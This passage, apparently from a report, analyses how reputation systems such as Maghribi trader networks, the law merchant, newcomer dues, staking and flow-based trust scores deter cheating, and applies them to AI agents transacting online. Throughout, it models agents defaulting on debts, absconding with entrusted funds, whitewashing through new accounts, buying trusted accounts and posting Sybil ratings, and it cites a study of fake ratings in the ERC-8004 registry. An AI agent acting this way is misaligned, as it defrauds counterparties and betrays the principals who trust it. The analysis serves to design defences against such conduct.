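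This arrangement takes much less effort than keeping everybody informed about everyone. Local traders also had a financial motive to watch each other, because officials sometimes made them cover a bankrupt colleague's debts to foreigners. This was a mild version of the medieval rule that a whole town was held responsible for its merchants.

Bernstein cites the historian Jessica Goldberg's finding that when traders did business in places off the postal routes, more than half of the deals their letters describe ended in a loss or a complaint about the agent. Remote places may have been risky for other reasons too, but this is what one would expect if agents behaved better where news about them could travel.

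Cheats also found it hard to start again. A typical merchant dealt with about fifty others at a time and had met many of them as an apprentice, while travelling on his master's business. Bernstein estimates that a middle-aged trader who lost these contacts would have needed years of expensive travel to replace them. New partners would have asked for references that he couldn't supply.

The network disciplined small traders better than large ones. Ibn Awkal and Nahray often answered letters late or neglected their partners' goods, and the partners usually complained politely and carried on, because they had more to lose from ending the relationship than the two merchants did. About 85% of the surviving letters went to the large Fustat merchants or to people who dealt with them directly. Small traders were least likely to cheat these people, so Bernstein warns that the letters may make the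 system look more effective than it was. All five disputed cases involve a large or well-connected trader, and none ends with anyone being completely excluded from trade.

Bernstein cites some modern evidence for the effect of connections, from a study of 38,000 research alliances between large drug companies and small biotechnology firms. The better connected the drug company was, the less likely it was to ask for an ownership stake, a common way to protect such a deal. The ability to damage a partner's reputation seems to have replaced part of that protection.

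### When nobody knows who cheated

A community may be able to punish cheating even if its members can't recognise one another, as the economist Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). In his model, traders pair up at random in each period and either deal honestly or cheat, without learning who their partner is. Everyone deals honestly until somebody cheats them, and from then on cheats everyone they meet. A single act of cheating therefore spreads through the group until the first cheater meets only other cheaters.

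Suppose two honest traders earn $10 each in a month, a trader who cheats an honest partner earns $20, and two traders who cheat each other earn nothing. With 1,000 traders, the number of cheats roughly doubles every month at first and reaches half the group after nine or ten months. Until then, the first cheat earns more than it would by being honest, but afterwards it earns less, and soon nothing. Staying honest is better only if δ is above about 0.93, compared with 0.5 if the same two traders always met. In a group of a million, the threshold rises only to about 0.965, because cheating takes just ten more months to spread to a thousand times as many traders.

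A worse problem in a large group is that victims may not want to carry out the punishment. A trader who has just met its first cheat can guess that most of the others are still honest. If it cheats its next partner, as the rule requires, it gains $10 now but speeds up the collapse of honest trade. A patient trader may prefer to absorb the loss and stay honest, but if victims do that, cheating doesn't spread and the first cheat goes unpunished. Kandori's result therefore holds for patient traders only when an honest trader who meets a cheat loses so much that a victim no longer wants to risk being honest.

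Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) offers a way round this problem. All the traders watch a public random signal, such as a number drawn every month, and after certain draws everybody forgets the past and is honest again. The group can choose how often this happens so that starting to cheat is only just unprofitable. A victim then has less reason to stay honest than the first cheat had, because the collapse of cooperation has already begun and will continue whatever the victim does. Victims therefore follow the rule, and potential cheats can expect them to.

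Accidents can also start a collapse. If a thousand traders make 500 deals a month and 2% of those deals fail by accident, ten collapses begin in the first month. Even if only one deal in 10,000 fails, there is about a 5% chance each month that honest trade will begin to break down. Ellison's restarts limit the damage, and he shows that the group can do nearly as well as if nobody ever cheated, if accidents are rare enough. But a bigger group makes more deals, so each deal has to be more reliable. A trader can also sabotage the market deliberately by cheating just once.

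A small amount of information removes most of these difficulties. Kandori also studied a group in which each trader carries a public label showing whether it has recently broken the rules. Partners can then punish only the offender, and sufficiently patient traders can stay honest in a group of any size, provided somebody keeps the labels accurate.

### A judge with a list and no police

Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast described such a record-keeper in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990). They had in mind the private judges of medieval merchant law, who served traders at fairs such as those of Champagne. The "law merchant" in their model can't seize property or arrest anyone. It answers questions, hears complaints and keeps a list of judgments that nobody has paid. Applied to the data-cleaning job, with invented fees, the system works like this:

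1. **Query.** Before taking the job, A pays $0.50 to ask whether B has any unpaid judgments.
2. **Trade.** If B has none, A does the work on credit, and B either pays the $100 or keeps it.
3. **Complaint.** If B keeps it, A can pay $5 to complain, but only if A made the query in step 1.
4. **Judgment.** If the record-keeper finds that B cheated, it orders B to pay A $110.
5. **Payment or a black mark.** B pays and keeps a clean record, or it refuses and the record-keeper reports the unpaid judgment to everyone who asks.

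In the original model either side can cheat, so both pay for a query. Here only B can cheat after A has done the work, so one query is enough.

We can check each step by working backwards. In step 5, B must choose between paying $110 and losing its future business with every trader who makes queries. If B earns $10 a month and δ is 0.95, that business is worth $190, so B pays. It would refuse if δ were below about 0.92. In step 3, A complains because it can spend $5 to collect $110. In step 2, B foresees this, so it does better to pay the $100 immediately. If everyone understands the system, the record-keeper hardly ever has to issue a judgment.

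A has good reason to make the query in step 1, even though B probably has a clean record. A trader who skips the query can't complain later, and B knows whether A made it. If A skipped it to save the 50 cents, B could keep the $100 without any risk. A therefore pays the fee and earns $9.50 on the job.

A also has its own reason to refuse a buyer with a black mark. The buyer has already lost its good record, so it would lose nothing more by leaving a second judgment unpaid, and it would not pay A. As in Greif's model, a trader that protects its own money also punishes those who cheated others.

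The record-keeper has to set the judgment against B between $100 and $190. Below $100, B would gain by defaulting and then paying the judgment, and above $190, B would accept the black mark instead. Fees also have to be small compared with the profit on a deal. A 50-cent query makes sense for a $100 job but not for a one-cent data request. Software can make queries almost free, but it is much harder to make careful judgments cheap.

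Under this system, a trader needs the answer to only one question about a prospective partner, and only when the two are about to deal. The trader doesn't have to know who cheated whom or why, or to have met the partner before.

### Why victims may keep quiet

Letting a cheater clear its name by paying also gives victims a reason to report it. If the punishment for cheating is permanent exclusion, A gains nothing by reporting B, because a ruined B has no reason to repay A. A would do better to go to B privately and accept, say, $60 for its silence. B then keeps its business, A recovers part of its loss, and the next supplier doesn't learn that B cheated. Bernstein cites a theoretical model by Nageeb Ali and David Miller in which permanent exclusion can give victims this kind of reason to hide that they were cheated.

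Greif describes a similar motive among merchants who relied on courts. A merchant with a claim against his agent was more likely to collect if other people kept employing the agent, so he had a reason not to tell them about the claim. This may help explain why Genoese merchants were so discreet. One historian Greif cites read thousands of letters in a sixteenth-century Genoese archive and found none that gave outsiders the details of a deal. By contrast, about 15% of the content of the Maghribi letters concerns the behaviour of other traders.

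The law merchant gives A $110 for filing a complaint and gives B a way to regain good standing. But A could still threaten to complain unless B pays it privately. A payment close to $110 does little harm, since B is no better off than if it had lost the case. If A is desperate and settles for $30, cheating becomes profitable for B.

### When the record-keeper takes bribes

B might also offer the record-keeper up to $110 to dismiss A's complaint. A dishonest record-keeper could threaten an honest B with a false black mark, which would cost B $190 in lost business.

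If traders believe that verdicts can be bought, they can no longer rely on a clean record, and they stop paying for queries. Milgrom, North and Weingast therefore treat the judge as one more party with future business to protect. Suppose the judge, who also keeps the records, answers 1,000 queries a month at 50 cents each. Before expenses, this future income is worth $9,500 at δ = 0.95, so it would be foolish to risk it for a $100 bribe.

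The record-keeper might still profit from taking a hundred such bribes in the same month. Like B's promise to its ten suppliers, its promise is credible only if its future business is worth more than everything it could gain by cheating all at once. Its fees therefore have to include a premium large enough to keep honesty worthwhile, as prices do in Klein and Leffler's model.

Traders also have to find out about the corruption. They normally learn about misconduct from the record-keeper, which won't report its own, so victims need another way to share information or a second record-keeper to turn to. Some Maghribi ports had more than one Merchants' Representative, and Bernstein suggests that competition for business helped keep their information accurate. A public ledger would let traders see whether anyone had altered old entries, but not whether a judgment was honest when the record-keeper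 entered it.

### Names, news and a reason to punish

The Maghribi traders and the law merchant could punish a cheat only because he kept the name under which he had cheated. Contagion works without names but needs a stable membership, since a cheat never runs out of victims if honest newcomers keep arriving. News of the cheating, or the contagion itself, also has to reach the cheat's next partners in time, and they need a reason to act on it. AI agents can spread news much faster than medieval merchants could, because a query to a shared database takes a fraction of a second, but they are less reliably tied to one name.

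New accounts are nearly free, so B can escape its bad record by opening another one. This takes about a minute, while a Maghribi trader caught cheating faced years of travel to rebuild his contacts. In the wage model, a cheat with a new name has the same chance of finding work as any stranger. If strangers find work half the time, the pay needed to keep an agent honest rises from $5 to $52.50. The basic law merchant system doesn't prevent this kind of cheating either, because an account with no history has no unpaid judgments. To deter it, traders would have to treat new accounts worse than old ones, which would also hurt honest newcomers.

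B can hide its total debt by secretly running many accounts. It can borrow $100 through each of a hundred accounts and default on all of them in the same second, before any lender can warn the others. It can also use the accounts to pose as several victims of a competitor. The law merchant is less vulnerable than gossip to these false accusations, because a complaint costs money and must concern an actual deal. False praise doesn't help B under the law merchant either, since its list contains only unpaid judgments.

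Copies of one model can fail together, which is especially harmful under contagion. If 100 of the 1,000 traders run on the same model and a faulty update makes all of them cheat in the same month, half the group is cheating within three months instead of nine or ten. Where accounts have names, traders can exclude only the accounts that failed, but they may still become wary of other users of the model, even those whose agents work properly.

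Greif's mechanism can still work when an agent's model changes without others knowing. His merchants avoid a cheat because he has little left to lose, not because of his character. If B's principal installs a new model that also tries to protect future business, B's good record still gives A a reason to trust B. The record doesn't help if the new model ignores future business altogether.

B's principal can't remove a black mark by erasing B's memory, because the record-keeper holds the list. Losing A's memory matters more, because A won't complain about a debt it has no information about. Contagion fails completely if operators reset their agents after every deal, because no victim would then pass the punishment on. Selling accounts creates a separate problem, since the buyer of a clean account can use its record to borrow and then default.

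Even if agents kept stable names and news of cheating spread quickly, many sellers would have no reason to join in the punishment. A seller who collects payment in advance, as most do under x402, runs no risk from a buyer with unpaid debts, so turning B away would only lose it a profitable sale. B could then keep buying, as Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter does, and would lose only the option of paying later. Researchers have begun to test whether language models that can gossip will shun a cheat, but an agent that follows its principal's interests has little reason to refuse a buyer who pays in advance.

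## When a bad name can be dropped or a good one sold

If B defaults and every supplier in the market refuses to deal with it, B can still abandon its account and open a new one. Economists call this whitewashing, and companies do it too. In *Names and Reputations*, McDevitt (2010) found that a residential plumbing firm with a record of complaints one standard deviation above the mean was 133% more likely than the average firm to change its name.

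Whitewashing is profitable unless a new name costs enough. Suppose B gains $100 by defaulting, and must then spend N dollars before its next deal to win the same trust under a new name. B does best to pay its debt if δN is at least $100, which at δ = 0.95 means N must be at least $105.26. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, derives the same condition for a seller who saves money by skimping on quality, and adds that advertising, low introductory prices or any other way of using up money would work equally well. In Ghosh and Ray's market, B's cost of this kind is the 15 deals it must make without profit.

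### Why newcomers must pay their dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) ask how much honest trade can survive when anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, traders meet in random pairs. If both are honest, each gains 1. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Each period, a fraction α of traders leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can look up every name's full history, but any trader can take a new name and look exactly like a newcomer.

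If names were permanent, traders could cheat anyone who had broken the rules in the previous period and be honest with everyone else. This rule fails when new names are free, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer and every partner will treat them honestly.

A harsher rule does work. When a newcomer meets a veteran with a good record, the newcomer must be honest and the veteran may cheat. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". If 10% of traders leave in each period, it deters a veteran as follows:

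1. By cheating an honest partner, the veteran gains 1 more than it would by being honest.
2. It has a 90% chance of still being in the market in the next period, where it has to start again as a newcomer.
3. Nine times out of ten it then meets a veteran who cheats it, so it loses 1 where it would have gained 1. Otherwise it meets another newcomer and gains 1, where as a veteran it could have cheated that newcomer and gained 2. On average, starting again costs it 1.9.
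4. The expected cost is therefore 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, which is more than the gain of 1.

Veterans need to cheat newcomers in only about 58% of periods, and a public random draw can determine which ones.

The dues are wasteful because a pair of traders gains 2 in total if both are honest, but only 1 if the veteran cheats. Averaged over all traders, the loss is α/(2 − α) of the gains from full honesty, where α is the share of traders who leave in each period. The loss is about 0.5% if α is 1%, 5% if α is 10% and 18% if α is 30%. If α is above about 38%, even cheating every newcomer would not deter whitewashing, because too few cheats would stay in the market long enough to be cheated as newcomers themselves.

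In a small market without accidents, traders could avoid this waste by mistreating newcomers only after a period in which some veteran cheated, and newcomers would then never suffer. But in a large market at least one deal goes wrong in almost every period, so newcomers would nearly always be mistreated. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other rule does much better if the market is large and accidents are rare but never absent. A veteran will cheat and start again unless it expects to earn sufficiently more than a newcomer. One trader's cheating has almost no effect on how a large market treats newcomers next time, so this gap in earnings must be permanent. The least wasteful way to create it is to let veterans take something from newcomers, since part of what the newcomers lose then goes to the veterans.

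By this measure, small trial deals are a more wasteful form of dues, because both sides give up profit. But the traders in Friedman and Resnick's model are nearly all alike, so the model leaves out a benefit of trials, which is that they reveal who is honest or competent.

In practice, a newcomer often has to take more of the risk. Friedman and Resnick cite a study of people who traded cards for the game Magic online, in which the person without a reputation had to send a card first. Similarly, an agent with a new account could pay in advance until it had a record. But as with Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter, the prospect of paying in advance won't deter B if it can do almost as well that way as on credit.

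The waste also depends on how long accounts last, because each new account incurs the dues again. A principal that runs a succession of agents behind the same account incurs them once, instead of each time it opens an account for a new task.

### Charging for names, or issuing one per person

A market could charge an entry fee instead of letting veterans cheat newcomers. The money isn't wasted, because somebody receives it. If the market shares it among existing traders, those who stay for an average length of time get back about what they paid. But Friedman and Resnick point out that traders who expect to leave soon would lose money, and others might stay just to collect their share.

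If the operator keeps the fees, a fee high enough to stop some traders from cheating can exclude others. Suppose that 10% of traders leave in each period, so that a trader expects to gain 10 from a lifetime of honest dealing, and that some traders are so rich that money matters only a hundredth as much to them. The fee must be about 111 to stop the rich traders from cheating and renaming themselves, but the others would not pay more than 10. Among agents, a $106 fee would deter a $100 default at δ = 0.95, but it would also keep out an honest agent that expects to earn $20 over its lifetime.

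Friedman and Resnick prefer to issue each person a single anonymous name for each market. An intermediary does this with a blind signature, a cryptographic method of signing something without seeing it:

1. The applicant creates a new pair of keys, and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a secret random number.
2. The applicant signs the request with a different key, which belongs to their legal identity.
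3. The intermediary checks that this person has not already had a name for this market, and signs the disguised key.
4. The applicant removes the random number. This leaves a certificate showing that the intermediary approved the new key.
5. The applicant trades under the new key. Anyone can check the certificate, but nobody, including the intermediary, can tell whose it is.

Traders can still open ordinary free accounts, but others won't trust those accounts. Holding a certificate therefore commits a trader to keeping one record, and other traders can treat certified newcomers well from the start. In the model, certificates restore full cooperation, apart from accidents, and exclude nobody.

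The intermediary might still guess who owns a name that appears in the market just after a request, so an applicant who cares about privacy should wait before using a new name. A cheat can also get extra names by persuading other people to apply. Using one name for all online trade would give partners more history to check, but it would also connect dealings that an honest trader may want to keep apart.

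For AI agents, the intermediary would have to count principals rather than agents, since anyone can start a thousand copies of a program. It would also have to decide whether a company with 50 agents should run them all under one name, and whether each of its subsidiaries can apply for its own.

### A good reputation also attracts money to steal

So far, this report has treated a good record as something an agent is afraid to lose. A good record also leads customers to trust the agent with more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can build a reputation, steal what customers have entrusted to it, and start again.

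The agent's record has two parts, each between 0 and 1. The reputation level, F, measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity, M, measures how much recent evidence supports them. Together they determine v, the volume of business customers entrust to the agent in each period. In the baseline version, v = √(F × M), so an agent with a reputation level of 0.9 attracts three times as much business when its maturity is 0.9 as when it is 0.1.

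In each period the agent chooses between two actions:

- **Continue.** The agent earns an honest fee, which is a share f of the volume. It also decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings.
- **Abscond.** The agent takes a share θ of the volume, pays a reset cost, and starts again with a nearly empty record.

The paper writes the discount factor as β. In the baseline, f is 0.06, θ is 0.7, the reset cost is 0.05, and a new account starts with F and M both at 0.01. If a perfect record attracts $1,000 of business a month, the agent can earn $60 a month honestly or take $700 once. Starting again costs $50, and the new account initially attracts $10 of business a month.

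A better record is always worth more to the agent, but the extra value may come from the fees it will bring or from the money the agent can steal. The paper defines the agent's temptation as the value of absconding minus the value of continuing.

Temptation has a simple formula if ratings change so slowly that we can treat the agent's record as fixed until it absconds. An honest agent then earns fv in every period, which is worth fv/(1 − β). An absconding agent gets θv, minus the reset cost, plus the value of its next account, which doesn't depend on how good the old one was. Each extra dollar of volume therefore adds f/(1 − β) to the value of honesty and θ to the value of absconding. Without a stake, temptation grows with reputation if

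θ(1 − β) > f.

In the baseline, this holds when β is below about 0.914. The table shows the agent's gain from absconding, with a minus sign where it does better to stay honest:

| Business per month | β = 0.90 | β = 0.91 | β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$35 | −$41 | −$89 |
| $500 | $5 | −$27 | −$289 |
| $1,000 | $55 | −$11 | −$539 |

The condition determines only whether temptation rises or falls as the record improves, and temptation can rise without absconding becoming profitable. At β = 0.91, the agent is more tempted at $1,000 than at $100 but never gains by absconding. At β = 0.90, absconding pays once the volume exceeds about $446 a month, so the agents with the best records are the ones that steal. At β = 0.95, a better record makes the agent less inclined to steal, as one would usually expect.

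The reset cost matters most for agents with little to lose. Without it, and with β at 0.95, an agent does best to abscond if its volume is below about $266 a month. It can steal $7 a month through one new account after another, instead of earning 60 cents a month honestly from each. An agent with more business still does best to stay honest. Whitewashing therefore appears in the model among small agents, but treating records as fixed exaggerates the problem by ruling out the growth that a small honest agent could expect.

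Splitting the work into smaller portions helps here, as it does with debts between A and B. If β is 0.90 per month but the agent handles its $1,000 in daily portions of about $33, it can steal only about $23 at a time, while its future fees are still worth about $570.

### What a cheat keeps, and what a stake adds

Gatta and colleagues also compare a cheat that has to start again with a new account and one that keeps its old account but receives a bad rating. In their model, starting again is usually worse for the cheat, because an old account keeps much of its value even after a bad rating.

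Suppose an agent has a score of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.81, and each month's events count for a tenth of both. If it steals and gets the worst possible rating, its score falls to 0.81. Its maturity rises slightly, because the month still adds to its history. Its business falls only from about $854 to $814 a month, whereas a new account would attract $10. In the paper's computer solution of the full model, where records can change, forcing the agent to restart generally reduces the share of possible records at which absconding is best.

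If a cheating agent can choose between its old account and a new one, it will pick whichever is worth more. To deter cheating, a market has to make the old account nearly worthless after a serious theft and also start new accounts with little trust. A system that averages a theft with hundreds of good reviews leaves the old account valuable, so it fails to deter the theft even if new accounts start with little trust.

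The paper also lets customers require a stake, an asset that the agent pledges in proportion to its volume and loses if it absconds. Suppose locking up money costs the agent with $1,000 of business at β = 0.90 about 3% a month. With a $100 stake, absconding is worth about $555 to the agent and honesty $570, so it stays honest. A stake of about $79 would be enough. If the agent cared only about the current month, the stake would have to be about $608, so the prospect of future business removes most of the need for a stake, but not all of it.

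But a stake also costs honest agents money, because they pay to keep it locked up in every period, while an absconder loses it only once. If each pledged dollar costs *a* dollars per period to keep locked up, the total cost is *a*/(1 − β) dollars. When this is more than $1, a larger stake can make honesty less attractive relative to absconding. For example, at β = 0.95, a $100 stake that costs 5.5% a month to maintain costs the honest agent $110 and the absconder only $100. With $1,000 of business, the agent's advantage from honesty falls from about $539 to $530.

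Gatta and colleagues show that, with records fixed, a larger stake never leads an honest agent to abscond, as long as locking up a dollar costs less than the fee on a dollar of business. In the computed results for the full model, absconding also generally falls as the stake rises. The paper leaves open what happens if locking up the stake costs as much as the whole fee.

Among agents that always stay honest, a larger stake lowers the quality of work. It makes extra business less profitable, so they spend less on earning good ratings. An operator therefore has reason to set the stake no higher than necessary and to let agents earn interest on it. Honest agents also make less effort when their scores are very high, because one more good rating brings them little new business, and more effort when they have a longer history.

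The simple formula is accurate only if ratings change slowly. It matches the full solution closely when a new period counts for a thousandth of the record. It matches poorly when a period counts for a tenth or a fifth, and temptation may then rise with reputation for some records and fall for others. The condition θ(1 − β) > f is therefore a weak guide to markets where a few reviews can determine whether an account succeeds or fails.

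The model also leaves out differences in how customers respond to the record, luck in ratings, and forged ratings. Most importantly, volume depends only on the record, so customers keep entrusting $1,000 to an agent even when they could work out that it will steal the money. At β = 0.90, customers who did this calculation would stop at about $446. The paper doesn't estimate its baseline figures from actual agent markets, so the threshold of 0.914 is an illustration. How fast temptation grows in practice depends on how much an agent can take from each job and how long it holds the money.

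### Selling a good account

An owner that wants to leave the market may also be able to sell its account, which can make the owner more honest just before it leaves. In the earlier example, the agent does best to default on $72 because its operator will shut it down at midnight. If its account would sell for $100 with a clean record and for nothing after a default, it does better to pay the debt and sell.

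*The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis 2002) shows that a market for names can give owners across a whole economy as much reason to work hard when they are about to retire as when they are just starting, because they can sell their names. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so each job affects what the owner will eventually receive.

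Anyone can buy a good name. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models firms whose only asset is their name, with customers who can't see when a name changes hands. Names always trade in this market, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good ones. If only good firms did, a good name would guarantee good work and customers would pay extra for it. Bad firms would then want it even more than good firms, which can build their own records, because bad firms have worse prospects without it, as Tadelis explains in the later paper.

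By the figures in *Tempting the Agent*, an account with $1,000 of business a month is worth $700 to a buyer who plans to steal once and disappear. It is worth $1,200 to an honest buyer if β is 0.95, but only $600 if β is 0.90, so in the second case the thief would win an auction for it. In general, the thief outbids the honest buyer when θ(1 − β) is greater than f, if we ignore what either could earn through a new account. Temptation grows with reputation under the same condition.

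Honest sellers may not gain overall from trade in names. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, find that if sellers discount the future, a market for trademarks leaves all of them worse off and typically reduces entry. Good sellers are more likely to receive money for their name when they retire, but they earn less from it while they work. Filipovich (2000) finds that in several model economies, trade in names doesn't improve the outcome and can make it worse.

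Sales also let a whitewasher avoid paying dues. If a newcomer's dues are $106 but a clean account sells for $60, B can default on $100 and return for $60. Honest newcomers also want to avoid the dues, so their bids should push the price of clean accounts up towards $106. The price may stay lower if many owners are leaving and selling at once.

Agent accounts are easy to transfer. Gatta and colleagues note that ERC-8004, a registry standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, represents each identity as an ERC-721 token, a transferable digital asset. Such a transfer is visible on the public ledger, unlike the sales in Tadelis's 1999 model. But an owner can sell the account secretly by handing over its private key. The buyer then has to trust that the seller hasn't kept a copy, which should make secret sales less attractive. If a company owns the account, buying the company also avoids a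 visible transfer.

Suppliers could treat any account as new after a visible transfer. This would stop a thief from openly buying a trusted account, but it would also leave the account with almost no resale value, so a departing owner would again have little reason to pay its last debts. In Tadelis's 2002 model, the total benefit to society can fall if customers see that a name has changed hands. A supplier could compromise by cutting the credit limit after a transfer and raising it again faster than it would for a stranger. The account would keep some resale value, and a buyer who planned to default could take less at first.

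This only works if the supplier knows something has changed. An owner can replace the model behind an account without selling anything, and the ledger won't show it. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe that established reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't deal with replaced code. They propose tying each account to both a responsible user and the code it runs, so that suppliers could respond to a new model as they would to a new owner.

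## When one party can run many accounts

Dues and entry fees can stop B from abandoning an account with a bad reputation, but B can still keep its main account and open a thousand others. These accounts can pose as B's satisfied customers, vouch for one another, or each borrow a small sum from A. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this tactic its name.

Suppose a marketplace shows each seller's average rating on a scale from 0 to 100. Three honest customers have rated seller B 50, 60 and 70, so its average is 60. B opens ten accounts and uses each one to buy a $1 job from itself and leave a rating of 100. Its average rises to about 91. B paid the $10 to itself, so the attack cost only the network fees. A rule that only paying customers can leave ratings wouldn't have prevented this, because B's accounts did pay.

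Douceur shows that asking existing members to vouch for new ones also fails. If the marketplace admits any account that three accepted accounts vouch for, an attacker with three accounts inside can add as many more as it likes.

Another approach is to make each account prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 1,000 members. If the tests happen at different times, it can reuse the same machines to pass as any number. Douceur concludes that a large open system can't prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority that certifies identities, unless all members have nearly equal resources and take the tests simultaneously. AI agents' resources are far from equal, since one operator may have a laptop and another a data centre.

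### Why a score that treats all accounts alike can be gamed

A marketplace that can't tell how many parties it has might still try to make fake accounts useless. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005), Cheng and Friedman study when this is possible. They treat a market as a network in which each account is a point and each rating or payment is a link. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, not on how the accounts are labelled. Average ratings and customer counts are symmetric.

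Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric score is safe from Sybil attacks. We can see why by imagining an attacker that copies the whole market:

1. The market has 500 accounts, and an honest seller called H has the highest score.
2. B opens 500 new accounts and gives them the same links to one another as the original accounts have.
3. The two halves of the market now have the same pattern. The score ignores names, so H's double must have the same score as H.
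4. B therefore owns an account that ties for first place.

The only symmetric score that avoids this problem gives every account the same number, which is useless to A. On a public blockchain, B can see all the links it would need to copy, though in practice it rarely needs to copy so many, as the ten fake ratings show.

A can avoid the problem by computing scores from its own position in the network. B can create a double of A too, but A knows which account is its own, so it can ignore praise from accounts it doesn't trust. Cheng and Friedman describe a family of such scores, based on paths and flows through the network, and give conditions under which they resist Sybil attacks. But starting from trusted accounts isn't always enough. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) lists EigenTrust, a system for file-sharing networks that relies on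 members chosen in advance, as still open to these attacks.

### Trust as a flow through a network

Maximum flow is one score that can work. Suppose five links connect A to two sellers, H and B, through A's existing partners C and D. Each link's limit is the amount of money one account would trust another with.

| Link | Limit |
|---|---|
| A trusts C | $30 |
| A trusts D | $20 |
| C trusts H | $25 |
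| D trusts H | $20 |
| D trusts B | $10 |

If we think of the links as pipes, A's trust in a seller is the largest amount that could flow from A to that seller. Up to $25 can reach H through C and another $20 through D, so A's trust in H is $45, compared with only $10 for B.

Now B opens 1,000 fake accounts that each trust B with $1 million. B's score stays at $10, because anything that flows from A to B or its fake accounts must pass through the link from D to B. A cut is a set of links that separates two parts of a network, and the flow between the parts can't exceed the cut's total capacity. B can add links on its own side of the cut, but only an honest account can add trust across it. Even if B tricked D into trusting it with $1,000, B's score would rise only to $20, the amount A trusts D with.

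A can still lose more than $10 in total, because the score only limits what it can lose to each account. If B trusts 1,000 fake accounts, each also gets a score of $10. If A then lets each account owe it $10, together they can default on $10,000. To prevent this, A has to count all their debts against the same $10 link. Cheng and Friedman's definition of sybil-proofness may also be too weak for other markets. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements for systems in which agents do work for one another.

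Maximum flow also gives an honest new seller a score of zero, because nobody has dealt with the seller yet, so it has no incoming links. A can't tell this seller apart from a fake account that B just opened.

### What agents found in an open registry

The largest test of open reputation for AI agents so far is ERC-8004, the standard that represents each agent as a transferable token. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and consists of three registries:

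- **Identity.** Anyone can register an agent and receive a numbered token. The token can point to a file that describes the agent and lists its services, with the addresses where other agents can reach them.
- **Reputation.** Any account can rate any agent, except that an agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it. A rating consists of a number and up to two labels saying what it measures. The reviewer can attach a file with proof of payment, but doesn't have to.
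- **Validation.** Independent checkers can record whether an agent's work passed a test. They might repeat the work themselves, or rely on a cryptographic proof or attestation.

The standard's contract averages the ratings of whichever reviewers the asker selects, so there is no official score. According to the specification, including everyone invites Sybil attacks. In principle, A could include only reviewers it trusts, in line with Cheng and Friedman's result. But the systems meant to help agents choose reviewers didn't yet exist when Xiong, Li and colleagues examined the registries for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

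The study covers every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, three blockchains that host the standard. There were 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. The study leaves out the validation registry because it had no confirmed deployment on these networks.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
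| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

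Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no link to a descriptive file. According to the abstract, 3%, 4% and 15% of agents have a "live" service endpoint, an address where other agents can use the service. However, this count includes any agent whose valid file declares a service, even if the service does not respond, so the share with working services may be lower. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents with usable descriptions use the same trading-agent template.

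One source can create many accounts for legitimate reasons. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent tokens on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses, which looks like a company registering agents for its users.

### How cheaply a rating can be faked

Even without Sybils, the ratings would be hard to use. Some reviewers rate out of 5, others rate out of 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars, so an average of these numbers is meaningless. The contract also accepts numbers of up to 38 digits, so a single reviewer can outweigh all the others. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

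Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would stop that trick but not the cheaper one of adding a false rating of 100. Counting only ratings that appear to use this range, the median agent needs one more rating of 100 to raise its average to 90. That rating costs $0.0027 on Base. Among agents to which Xiong and colleagues could attribute payments, the median had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of the false rating.

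Few reviewers provide evidence that they used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings include neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses, to anyone. A also can't rely on the few ratings that include a supposed proof of payment, because the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 92.6% of these ratings come from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without any evidence.

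### How the study identified Sybils

A new blockchain account usually needs some of the network's own currency to pay fees before it can post a rating. Xiong and colleagues looked up which account first sent this currency to each reviewer, then which account first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same account.

This method can flag innocent people. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may appear to have the same funder. Xiong and colleagues exclude funding from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, but they describe no filter for exchanges' ordinary wallets. The method can also miss an attacker who funds each account from a different source. The percentage for BNB Smart Chain is based on a small sample, with 45 of only 76 reviewers flagged.

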